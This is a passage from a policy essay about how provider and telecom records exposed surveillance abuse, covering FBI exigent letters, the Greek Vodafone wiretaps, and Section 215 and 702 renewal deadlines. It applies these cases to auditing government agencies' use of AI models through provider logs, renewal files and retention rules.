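Microsoft had good reason to pursue Storm-2139, which had broken into its customers' accounts and used its service to make prohibited images. Developers also have good reason to look for anyone who copies their models. OpenAI traced more than 15,000 accounts to one copying campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company Alibaba, and says Alibaba used the answers to train competing models.

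The Chinese-linked operations that OpenAI exposed in June also targeted OpenAI. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes one group of accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and also covers false claims about ChatGPT. Being a target helps explain why OpenAI spent time on the operations, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

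Publishing the surveillance cases was less obviously in Anthropic's commercial interest, and it deserves some credit for doing so. But acting on them cost the company little. Anthropic lists users from China, Iran and West Africa, along with commercial spyware vendors. It doesn't offer Claude in China or Iran, and the Malian consultant was a single subscriber. Cutting off a defence ministry with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be a harder decision, so these reports are weak evidence that a developer would expose its largest government customers.

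Flock's incentives changed with public opinion. The company depends on police departments for business, and in 2025 it defended itself while outsiders examined the logs. By the time it made audits compulsory, dozens of cities and agencies had ended their relationships with it, according to Fortune. Another newspaper investigation would by then have hurt its business more than an audit that led to the dismissal of a few officers.

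Outsiders could check the Flock findings because many agencies held entries for the same searches. If one department had altered its log, a reporter could have compared it with another's. Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 can be challenged in court, but Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its filings to keep them from spreading further, so the public can't examine them.

Developers' reports are harder to check, although some contain claims that others can test. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. The Council asked them about the institute,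 and none had heard of it. Anthropic found a post on the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa's X account that was word for word the same as text Claude had written. Anyone can read the post, but only Anthropic and its user can confirm where the text came from.

Independent investigators can do more when they have access to the underlying records. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, used such records to reconstruct an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. For the Malian platform, the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary, because the conversations are in Anthropic's files and the software is on machines in Mali.

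## What telephone company records revealed about surveillance abuse

Nobody outside Anthropic could demand its files on the Malian platform, but in the 2000s American auditors could demand files from three telephone companies that had helped the FBI get call records, often unlawfully. The auditors used those files to reconstruct much of what the FBI had failed to write down. Greek investigators looking into the tapping of their own government were less successful, because the telephone company had lost or destroyed much of the evidence.

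### The FBI's emergency letters

A telephone company's toll records list the date, time and length of each call and the numbers at both ends. In terrorism and espionage investigations, the FBI can demand these records with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. A senior official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation. FBI policy required approval in four steps.

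After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI agents in New York wanted telephone records faster. A telephone company placed a fraud analyst in their office who could search its databases on the spot. At first, he did so in response to grand jury subpoenas. In November 2002, agents began giving him "exigent letters" instead. In these letters, they requested records because of "exigent circumstances" (an emergency) and promised that prosecutors would serve subpoenas "as expeditiously as possible".

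The practice spread in 2003 to the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, which analysed telephone records for other investigators and had no authority to issue national security letters. The unit had issued at least 722 exigent letters by November 2006, and other FBI staff signed 76 more, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). The unit's letters covered more than 2,000 different telephone numbers. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that many of the letters involved no emergency and that in most cases nobody had sought a subpoena. Only 77 of the 722 letters gave a date range, so the FBI often received records for longer periods than it would have with a proper request.

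By 2004 three telephone companies had staff working inside the unit under contract. The Inspector General calls them Companies A, B and C because their names are classified. Their employees had FBI e-mail accounts and desks next to the unit chief's office, and their computers were connected to their employers' records. They went to the unit's meetings and happy hours, and one employee kept an e-mail folder called "TEAM USA".

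Employees of all three companies sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves and gave them to agents to sign. One employee put an icon on his computer desktop to produce them quickly. An agent who signed 139 letters said that company staff often handed him the letter after they had given him the records.

The company employees usually knew little about the investigations. One from Company A told the auditors that "it wasn't my place to police the police". Company B's employee refused the first exigent letter he saw, in September 2004, until his supervisor told him to honour such letters and make sure the legal paperwork followed. Two years later, on the advice of Company B's lawyers, he began requiring FBI staff to certify that someone was in danger of death or serious injury.

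Agents often asked for records without even a letter, by e-mail, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes. These requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers. In what the unit called a "sneak peek", a company employee searched the database and described the results or let an agent look at the screen. Company C's employee estimated that he had done this about 300 times, for nearly half of the requests he received from the unit.

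The FBI also used these shortcuts to get journalists' phone records. In one leak investigation, an agent signed an exigent letter for the records of reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, although nobody recalled telling him there was an emergency. The FBI lacked the Attorney General's approval, which federal rules require for reporters' records. It kept the records in a database for more than three years, until the auditors determined that it had obtained them improperly.

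### How the auditors reconstructed the practice

Congress ordered the first audit in the law that renewed the Patriot Act, the surveillance and counterterrorism law it had passed after the 2001 attacks. It required the Inspector General to review the FBI's use of national security letters, including any illegal use. The auditors discovered the exigent letters in 2006 during that review. The FBI's general counsel heard about the letters that July, shortly after the auditors' first interviews, and first saw one in December, when the auditors showed her some. Lawyers in her office had known about the letters since late 2004 and had tried to speed up the missing paperwork instead of stopping the practice.

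The FBI's own database would not have exposed the exigent letters, because FBI staff compiled it from the approval memos for national security letters, and exigent letters didn't have any. The database was also missing some national security letters. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) compared it with 77 investigation files and found 17% more national security letters in the files. The review estimated that about 8,850 requests from 2003 to 2005, or 6% of the total, were missing from the database.

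The FBI hadn't kept copies of the exigent letters either. The auditors obtained all 798 by subpoenaing the three companies. The unit had relied on the companies to tell it which requests still lacked legal paperwork. In January 2005, Companies B and C gave the unit a list of 188 telephone numbers for which paperwork was still missing, about two-thirds of the numbers it had asked them about in 2004.

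The companies' files also documented requests for which no letter existed. Company C's employee kept a log of what the unit asked for and wrote "no paper" beside many searches. In an entry for August 2006, he recorded that the unit's chief had requested a sneak peek at four numbers. The chief, who had told the auditors that he had no first-hand knowledge of sneak peeks, said he didn't remember the request. Companies A and B kept no such log, but they could retrieve records of the searches their employees had run.

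Even the companies' files were probably incomplete. One New York agent thought he had signed 50 or 60 exigent letters, but the auditors found only 19 with his signature. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI had issued more than 798 letters, but couldn't establish the exact number.

The auditors also couldn't tell from the files whether an emergency had existed, since agents didn't have to explain one in the letter. They therefore interviewed more than 100 current and former FBI employees, including 31 of the 32 people who had signed letters. In one major operation, the unit had requested records on more than 400 numbers, and the supervisors responsible told the auditors that the circumstances had not been exigent. The FBI later argued that the law's emergency exception might have justified its requests. The Inspector General accepted that some might have qualified, but it was hard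 to tell which ones because documentation was missing.

The auditors also gave the companies' copies to the FBI, which used them to help decide what to do with its records on 4,379 numbers. These numbers appeared in the exigent letters and in 11 improper national security letters that FBI officials had signed in 2006 to cover records they already had. The FBI decided to delete its records on 739 of the numbers.

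The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, when the first audit came out, and the phone company employees had left the FBI's offices by early 2008. *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2008) credited the FBI with significant progress but found similar misuse of national security letters in 2006. Federal prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the exigent letters.

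### The tapping of the Greek government

Unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network between August 2004 and March 2005. Their targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, draws on hundreds of pages of testimony to the Greek parliament to explain how the intruders did it.

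The intruders took over a wiretapping function meant for the police. Ericsson, which made Vodafone's telephone exchanges, supplied the function as two programs. Telephone company staff enter each warrant in the first program, and the second carries out the tap. Each program keeps a list, so an auditor can compare the lists to look for taps that nobody requested. Vodafone had received the second program in a 2003 upgrade but hadn't bought the first, so it had no list of requests to compare with the taps.

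The intruders planted software that ran the tapping program directly and sent a copy of each call to one of 14 "shadow" phones. The software hid the list of targets in its own part of the exchange's memory. It also let the intruders switch off the log of commands and the alarm that would have warned Vodafone that the log was off.

On 24 January 2005, the wiretappers updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's engineers examined copies of the exchange's memory, which the exchange saves at regular intervals to help with repairs, and found the hidden program and the list of targets. Investigators could work out from older copies when the taps had been active, as well as whom the targets had spoken to, when and for how long.

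Identifying the intruders was much harder. Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and on 8 March Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered its removal, which almost certainly alerted the intruders. Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of planning Vodafone's network, died in an apparent suicide on 9 March. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection between his death and the taps. The government learned of the taps on 10 March but kept the affair secret for almost a year, as The Intercept (2015) also recounts. Much of the evidence was gone by the time the public heard about it.

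| Evidence | What happened to it | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Log of commands on the exchange | Vodafone kept it for only five days | How the intruders installed the software |
| Access logs on two of three servers | An upgrade erased them in July 2005, and Vodafone had no backup | Who had connected to the exchanges |
| Visitors' book at one exchange | Vodafone destroyed it after six months, under its normal rules | Who was in the building when the software changed |
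| Location of the shadow phones | Nobody measured it before Vodafone removed the software | Where the listeners were |

The exchange's visitors' book, which Vodafone destroyed, might have been the most useful record. According to a Greek state report, the last person to use the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. The exchange stood on the grounds of Intracom, a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson. Intracom's own visitor records survived, but they wouldn't have listed its employees, who were among the few people with the skills to write the program.

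Vodafone kept the command log only briefly because the log shared disk space with billing data, which the company considered much more important. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), a blog post by a computer scientist at Columbia University, concluded that everyone who designs or runs a system should care about logging, not only security staff. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the American embassy.

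Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone could have caught the intruders much earlier from its call records. Whenever a target made or received a call, the exchange also connected to a shadow phone, so a statistical comparison might have revealed the pattern. Telephone companies already ran this kind of analysis for marketing.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

That comparison would have worked because a call record shows two telephone numbers and a time, while a compute bill shows one customer and a quantity. If Vodafone had kept only the equivalent of a compute bill, it would have known how many minutes 14 customers had used, but not whose calls they were listening to. When an agency uses AI to monitor someone, the person's name is likely to appear only in the prompts or files, which the provider may not keep.

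The FBI case offers a closer parallel, because the auditors relied more on records of the FBI's requests than on records of calls. Company C's log showed who had asked for what, much as an invocation log that included prompts would show which officer had asked an AI model about whom. Software can write an invocation log automatically, without depending on one conscientious employee. If the log left out the prompts, it would not show whom the officer had asked about.

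Telephone companies also had a legal reason to keep the FBI's letters, and that reason may not apply to an AI company. The law generally forbids telephone companies to give the government a customer's records without legal process or an emergency, so they needed evidence that the FBI had asked for them. An AI company that transcribes recordings for the FBI isn't handing over its own customers' records. It needs to keep enough records to get paid, but its contract may forbid it to keep the recordings or transcripts.

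Auditors' subpoenas might also obtain less in an AI case. In the telephone case, the auditors obtained the letters, which were the companies' correspondence with the FBI. An agency's prompts to an AI model would be customer content, which is much harder to obtain unless the agency consents.

Someone who read only the invoices in the FBI case would have had no reason to suspect that agents were skipping the legal steps. The FBI paid all three companies under written contracts for quick access to telephone records, which it could lawfully buy. Before late 2006, the only FBI lawyers who reviewed those contracts were procurement specialists.

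Prevelakis and Spinellis recall an older computer case in which a billing error exposed a spy. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and spent ten months tracing it to a German programmer who was selling American defence secrets to the KGB. The accounts exposed the programmer because he was an intruder, like someone using stolen keys to AI models, rather than an official using a tool that his agency paid for.

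The telephone companies also took part in the abuse they recorded. In one leak investigation, an FBI agent mentioned a reporter's mobile number to a Company A analyst, who then searched the reporter's calls on his own initiative, without any legal order. The analyst's employer had records of his searches, but his closeness to the FBI made him unlikely to report them. Microsoft's engineers had a similar relationship with Unit 8200, with whom they were in daily contact while building its storage system. When a provider's staff are this involved, investigators may still be able to use its records, but they shouldn't count on the provider to report the abuse.

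Company B's employee raised concerns, but he took them to his supervisor and to the chiefs of the FBI unit, who already knew about the letters. The practice continued for about two years after he first objected. It ended because auditors from outside the FBI were legally required to look for misuse and could make the companies hand over their files.

### The programme that insiders exposed

Newspaper reporting, rather than such an audit, exposed the largest American telephone surveillance scandal of those years. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor some international calls and e-mails of people in the United States without court warrants. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the programme in *The New York Times* on 16 December 2005, relying on anonymous current and former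 officials. The newspaper had held the story for about a year after the White House asked it not to publish.

Telephone companies had cooperated with the NSA's programme, so they must have had some record of it. But the programme was highly classified, and the companies had no obvious way to tell the public about it. In the FBI case, Congress had asked for an audit of a power it knew about, but few members knew that the NSA's programme existed, and those who did had to keep it secret.

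The best-known evidence from inside a company came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. In early 2006 he gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation internal documents about equipment in AT&T's San Francisco building. They described devices that split the light in fibre-optic cables and sent a copy of the internet traffic to a room that, according to Klein, the NSA controlled. These were company records too, but the public learned of them because an employee kept copies and came forward. Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records in the same way in 2013.

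Klein's documents had some of the same limits as a compute bill. They showed what equipment AT&T had installed and how much traffic it could copy, but not which messages the NSA read or why. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T, and a full trial might have forced the company to produce more records. The government argued that the case would reveal state secrets. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from such lawsuits to telephone companies that had helped with the programme, and a judge dismissed the case the following year.

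## Whether renewal deadlines bring abuse to light

When Congress renewed parts of the Patriot Act that were about to expire, it also ordered the audit that exposed the FBI's exigent letters. Two other American surveillance powers have come up for renewal often enough to test whether deadlines regularly expose abuse: Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect telephone records in bulk, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Deadlines helped expose some of the misuse of both, mainly by creating record-keeping duties that proved useful years later. Leaks, courts and standing audits exposed most of the rest.

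### How a deadline could expose misuse

An agency whose power is about to expire needs votes to renew it, so legislators can ask for something in return. If the power were permanent, the agency could refuse to answer their questions and still keep it. Before the vote, legislators might demand to know, for example, how many Americans the agency searched for last year. They might also write lasting requirements into the renewal, such as audits, a log of searches or the publication of court opinions by the government. Auditors and judges then use the records to look for violations. If their findings become public before the next deadline, legislators can use them to demand more.

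Renewal deadlines can fail to expose abuse if legislators don't know a programme exists or if nobody logged the searches that auditors need to count. An agency may also hold back a damaging document until after the renewal vote. Legislators have little leverage if the agency is sure they will never let the power lapse.

Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on liberty and national security, told the Senate that Section 702 was one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date, and called its expiry "a rare and vital opportunity" to reverse a broader drift towards warrantless surveillance.

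### Section 215 and the secret telephone programme

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, for an order to obtain "any tangible thing" for a national security investigation. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed the section, the court accepted the government's argument that telephone companies' entire call records were relevant to terrorism investigations. Companies then sent the NSA bulk records of the numbers, times and durations of their customers' calls, under orders that the court renewed about every 90 days.

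Congress extended Section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011, and the public learned nothing about the programme. The Justice Department had prepared a classified paper on the programme for members of Congress, but in 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee didn't share it with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why.

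The government reported 212 applications for Section 215 orders in 2012, but that published count didn't show outsiders that a few of the orders covered millions of people.

The NSA had also broken the court's rules. In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking incoming call records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. In response, the judge made the agency seek approval for individual searches. Congress voted for the first of the four extensions later that year, but the public didn't hear about the violations until 2013.

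Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 began with one of the court's orders, which required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records every day. Legislators therefore knew about the bulk collection when Section 215 next came up for renewal, on 1 June 2015. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that the section didn't authorise it. Congress let the section lapse for a day and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme. The deadline helped reformers to act on what the leak had revealed.

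Under the new law, the companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order for each telephone number it wanted to investigate. It could then obtain the records of that number's contacts and of the contacts' contacts. The law also required more detailed statistics, which showed that the NSA had collected more than 434 million call records in 2018 for 11 targets.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new system since 2015. Telephone companies had sent the agency some data that it had no authority to receive, and it couldn't reliably separate those records from the rest. No renewal was pending, so a deadline did not prompt the announcement. The episode also shows that provider records may be wrong even when the provider has no motive to falsify them.

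The next deadline did bring out new information. In August 2019, four months before the section was due to expire, the director of national intelligence confirmed that the NSA had suspended the programme, but he still asked Congress to renew the power permanently. In February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, reported that the programme had cost $100 million since 2015 and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports contained information the FBI didn't already have, and only one of those led to an investigation. The board found no deliberate abuse. Its report gave legislators a good reason to end the programme, but it was about waste and error more than misuse.

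Section 215 expired in March 2020, after a short extension, because the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal. But the government can still use it for investigations that began before the expiry and for alleged offences that predate it. According to The American Prospect (2026), the number of unique identifiers linked to information collected under the section rose by 324% in 2025, to more than 268,000. Goitein told the magazine that this was the highest number ever. The government didn't answer the magazine's questions about the figures, which appeared in an annual report that the law requires whether or not a power is up for renewal.

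### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

The FBI can search messages collected under Section 702 using an American's name, telephone number or e-mail address. For years it resisted saying how often it did this. It couldn't easily have given a number, because its systems didn't distinguish searches for Americans from other searches.

A deadline helped to change that. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it required agencies to keep a record of each search term that identified an American. The FBI's first plan for complying was inadequate, and the surveillance court made the FBI do more. In 2022, more than four years after the renewal, the government finally published a figure of up to 3.4 million searches for 2021.

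Better records also helped Justice Department auditors find improper searches, which they reported to the court. In March 2022 the government notified the court of more than 278,000 searches that had broken the rules. Goitein's testimony describes who the FBI had searched for:

- people who had protested against the police killing of George Floyd (141 searches)
- 19,000 donors to a political campaign
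- members of Congress, journalists and political commentators
- people who came to FBI offices to make repairs or report crimes
- agents' own colleagues and relatives

In a later case, agents searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations.

The 2018 renewal had also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in criminal investigations. Goitein counts at least 100 occasions over six years when the requirement applied, and the FBI never obtained an order. Legislators could establish this, as could anyone else, because the government had to report the number of cases and the number of orders separately.

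The court's opinion on the 278,000 searches became public in May 2023, 13 months after the judge signed it and seven months before Section 702 was due to expire. The coming renewal vote may have sped up its release, but an earlier law required the government to review important opinions for publication.

The opinion shaped the debate over the next renewal, when the law nearly lapsed, according to Newsday. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and changed the rules. FBI staff must now get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval and write down a justification before searching for an American. The Justice Department audits every such search. With some exceptions, the FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, although Goitein notes that this ban would have blocked only four of the 57,094 searches in 2023. Many of the other reforms made existing FBI policies law.

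The reported number of searches fell steeply, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026):

| Year | FBI search terms identifying Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

PCLOB's staff also found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches complied with the rules in the first year after the 2024 renewal, and concluded that the reforms appeared to be working. Only one member was serving when the report came out, so the full board never voted on it.

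Both figures leave out an unknown number of searches. In 2024 the FBI had a filter that let an agent pick a person from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't class this as a search, so agents didn't seek approval or record a reason, and the system wasn't set up to log each use. Justice Department lawyers later decided that these were searches, but they had no historical data to check them. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI deactivated the filter.

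Goitein finds it highly implausible that the 2024 law alone caused a fall of more than 90% in one year. Some agents may have used the filter. Others may have stopped making searches they were entitled to make. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline could be deterring people. The log isn't enough to settle the question because it covers only one way of looking somebody up.

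### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has to renew Section 702, and collection under it also needs regular renewal. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise collection for up to a year at a time and need the surveillance court's approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. The court reviews the agencies' rules and their record of complying with them. On 17 March 2026 it approved another year of collection but objected to filter tools. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the one it had shut down, and the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

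The opinion was secret, and Congress was due to vote on renewal in April. *The New York Times* revealed the ruling on 9 April, using unclassified talking points that the administration had written to win the vote and sent to members of Congress. Without the deadline, there might have been no talking points to leak, though *The American Prospect* credits the press alone for the disclosure.

Wyden then tried to use the deadline to obtain the opinion, proposing that a 45-day extension also require the opinion's rapid release. Senator Tom Cotton, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, objected to that version but joined the committee's vice-chairman, Mark Warner, in a letter asking the government to publish the opinion within 15 days. The request wasn't binding, and the government didn't comply.

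After several short postponements of the deadline, seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate in early June to block an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected another on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and Section 702 expired at the end of the following day. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributes the Democrats' opposition to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, so the FBI's searches weren't the immediate reason.

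Surveillance continued after the law lapsed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 because the court had already approved a year of collection. The agencies lost little from the lapse, so they had less reason to make concessions.

The government also missed a deadline for publishing the March opinion. The 2024 renewal gives it 180 days to finish reviewing such opinions for release. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the previous year's opinion after 178 days, when no vote was near (ODNI, 2025). In 2026, the 180 days ran out in September, while Congress was deciding whether to revive the power, and the opinion stayed secret (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Laperruque (2026) argues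 in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. The advocacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November.

By late November Congress had still not renewed Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republicans were considering attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and would take control in January. Jim Himes, in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the law before then because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Warner also supported an early renewal. Wyden opposed one without major reforms, such as requiring a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

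### What the deadlines caused

Few of the disclosures came from a deadline alone.

| What came out | Who brought it out | Part played by a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's exigent letters, 2007 | Inspector General | The 2006 renewal ordered the audit |
| Bulk telephone records, 2013 | Edward Snowden | None; four extensions had passed in secret |
| Faulty telephone data, 2018 | NSA | No renewal was pending |
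| Cost and value of the telephone programme, 2020 | PCLOB | Published weeks before expiry |
| 3.4 million FBI searches, 2022 | ODNI's annual statistics | The 2018 renewal required records of searches |
| 278,000 improper searches, 2023 | Justice Department auditors and the court | Published seven months before expiry, perhaps by coincidence |
| Unlogged FBI filter, 2025 | Justice Department lawyers and the court | The 2024 renewal limited the time for reviewing opinions |
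| Further filters, 2026 | *The New York Times* | The leaked talking points were for the renewal debate |

Renewal deadlines helped most when Congress used them to impose duties that continued after the vote. Asking for a particular document just before a vote worked badly, because that was when the government had the most to lose by releasing it. Since 2011, members of Congress have asked for even a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications the government collects under Section 702. Congress has renewed Section 702 three times since then, and Goitein says the government still hasn't provided an estimate.

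The court's yearly review was better at finding violations. The agencies had to account for past violations, and the judge could demand changes before approving another year. But the public learned of the findings only when the government published them or somebody leaked them.

### Renewing permission to use AI

Under periodic renewal, compute providers could repeat their identity checks on large customers each year. Agencies could lose permission to use an AI system unless a legislature or senior official approved it again. Contracts, storage limits and allocations of computing power could also expire on a set date.

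Repeated identity checks would be most useful against companies that lie about their work. If customers had to renew every year the statement of purpose that Egan and Heim propose, the provider could compare last year's answer with last year's use. A company that had promised to run only finished models, but whose chips showed the steady load of a training run, would have to explain the mismatch or file a second false statement. Annual checks would do much less to restrain a police force or defence ministry, whose identity nobody doubts.

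For government agencies, renewal deadlines should apply to uses of AI and exceptions to the rules. Under 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, an agency's chief AI officer can grant written waivers of safeguards for high-impact AI. If each waiver had an expiry date, the officer would have to say what had happened under it and why the agency still needed it. But the guidance doesn't cover national security systems, where outsiders have the most trouble finding out what an agency does.

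Expiry dates work better in contracts and allocations than in laws because the provider can switch off the service on the day they pass. When Section 702 expired, a year-long court approval remained in place. If Microsoft had made the Israeli defence ministry's storage allowance expire each year, somebody at the company would have had to renew it about three times between 2022 and the middle of 2025. Each renewal would have left a record of who approved it, when and why. The periodic policy reviews that Microsoft has promised may not produce such a record.

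The 2026 debate over Section 702 shows how a renewal deadline for one surveillance power can prompt questions about AI. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* proposed dozens of questions for Congress to ask before voting, including whether the surveillance court had received a full description of every AI system used in the programme. It also proposed requesting contracts with companies that sell personal data, and an explanation of OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense, which forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Investigators couldn't use a log to check compliance with that term unless somebody first defined "unconstrained".

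The article also cites a 2021 letter in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search Americans' phone-location data five times in two and a half years. The article calls for the agency to disclose the number since then and to promise to tell Congress if the rate rises significantly. The same idea would work for AI. Permission could be reviewed early if use passed a set level, so that a project that grew tenfold in six months wouldn't run unexamined until its second anniversary.

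### What a renewal file should contain

An agency seeking renewal will want to submit a description of the system, some examples of its successes and a total for the year. A file of that kind is of little use as evidence because a reader can't catch the agency in a contradiction. To be useful, the file should combine the agency's account with records from the provider that the agency didn't write:

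- monthly charges, numbers of requests and amounts of storage, which the provider sends straight to the overseer, along with the agency's original estimate of what it would need
- the number of people the agency searched for or monitored, as well as the number of warrants, contracts or orders
- a list of every tool that can reach the data, including those that keep no log
- a random sample of requests, with the prompts and the matching case files, which the auditor chooses
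- every waiver, emergency use and increase in a storage or spending limit, with the name of the person who approved it
- past violations, how somebody discovered them and what the agency did about them
- any period for which logs are missing, or for which the provider had agreed not to keep prompts

The second item comes from Section 215, where a count of 212 applications did not show that the programme covered millions of people. The third comes from the FBI's filter. An AI assistant could create the same gap if an analyst can find a person by asking it a general question without typing a name.

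A legislator could compare the 5,000 hours of transcription on the provider's bill with the 1,200 or so that would be expected from the wiretapping unit's warrants for 20 telephone lines. She could then check the case files to see whether a backlog accounted for the rest. Without the bill, she would have to rely on the unit's own assurance that it had transcribed only calls covered by the warrants.

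The right sample size depends on what the auditor hopes to catch. Suppose an agency made 7,413 searches in a year, as the FBI reported for 2025, and 1.34% of them broke the rules, the rate PCLOB's figures imply for the first year after the 2024 reforms. About 99 searches would be improper. A random sample of 50 would have about an even chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 would have a 93% chance. But if the only abuse was a detective's five searches for his former wife, a sample of 200 would miss all five about 87% of the time. Sampling is suited to finding common violations, but an auditor looking for a lone abuser would do better to check every search for warning signs, such as a case number that doesn't exist.

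The prompts in the sample could contain private information about the people an agency was watching, so the auditor might read them at the agency and report only the results. The provider would also need legal permission to answer the overseer. The telephone companies knew how many customers' records they were sending to the NSA, but secrecy orders forbade them to disclose the number.

### Routine, secrecy and disruption

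Renewal can become routine. American agencies long had to reauthorise their computer systems at least every three years, until the budget office told them to replace that cycle with continuous monitoring. Short extensions can become routine too. Congress extended Section 215 four times in 17 months, which left little time for new evidence to emerge between votes. Attaching a renewal to the defence bill can also make it routine, since few legislators will vote against the whole military budget to stop one surveillance power.

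A renewal can even widen the power. Three days before the House voted on Section 702 in 2024, supporters unveiled an amendment that greatly expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help with surveillance. Goitein says a court ruling, reportedly about a cloud computing data centre, prompted the amendment. The Justice Department promised to use the new definition narrowly and has told PCLOB that it has done so, but the text covers almost any business with access to communications equipment.

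The court's yearly review has not always been a formality. In February 2025, the judge reviewing a plan to collect information on drug trafficking rejected the NSA's and CIA's proposed rules for handling Americans' messages and gave the agencies 30 days to fix the problems. The judge could do this because the agencies needed the court's approval, which wasn't automatic. An AI permission should also require approval that isn't automatic, and should need its own vote if a legislature decides on it.

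Secrecy is harder to overcome. Besides withholding the March 2026 opinion, the government has resisted outside requests when votes were near. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, says the FBI stonewalled its lawsuits for records of improper searches before both the 2024 and the 2026 deadlines. Legislators could reduce the incentive to delay by making the file a condition of renewal, so that permission ends if the file is late. They could also require a public version with totals and a classified one that every voting member may read. Neither would have exposed the bulk telephone programme to the public, but if a classified file had reached the whole House in 2011, members would at least have learned what they were renewing.

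Supporters of Section 702 object that lapses endanger useful work. According to PCLOB, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information the NSA had obtained under the section. If collection had stopped in June 2026, the loss could have been serious. But a lapse that changes nothing gives the agency no reason to cooperate. For AI, a compromise would be to let existing work continue for a month or two after the deadline while blocking new users, targets and larger allocations. For example, an ambulance service could keep using software that sorts emergency calls, but a police force couldn't add people to a watch list until it had produced its file.

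A lapse could also destroy evidence. If an agency loses its permission and closes its cloud account, the provider may delete the logs on its normal schedule, before anyone has examined them. A law that sets an expiry date for an AI system should therefore require the provider to keep the records until the overseer has finished reviewing them.

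## Whether the records still exist when someone asks

Providers delete most of their detailed records on a schedule, even when the customer keeps its account. Amazon and Microsoft keep their default management logs for 90 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete business customers' API prompts within 30 days. Abuse by officials often takes years to come to light, and by then an investigator may find only the bills and whatever the customer chose to save.

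### What providers keep by default

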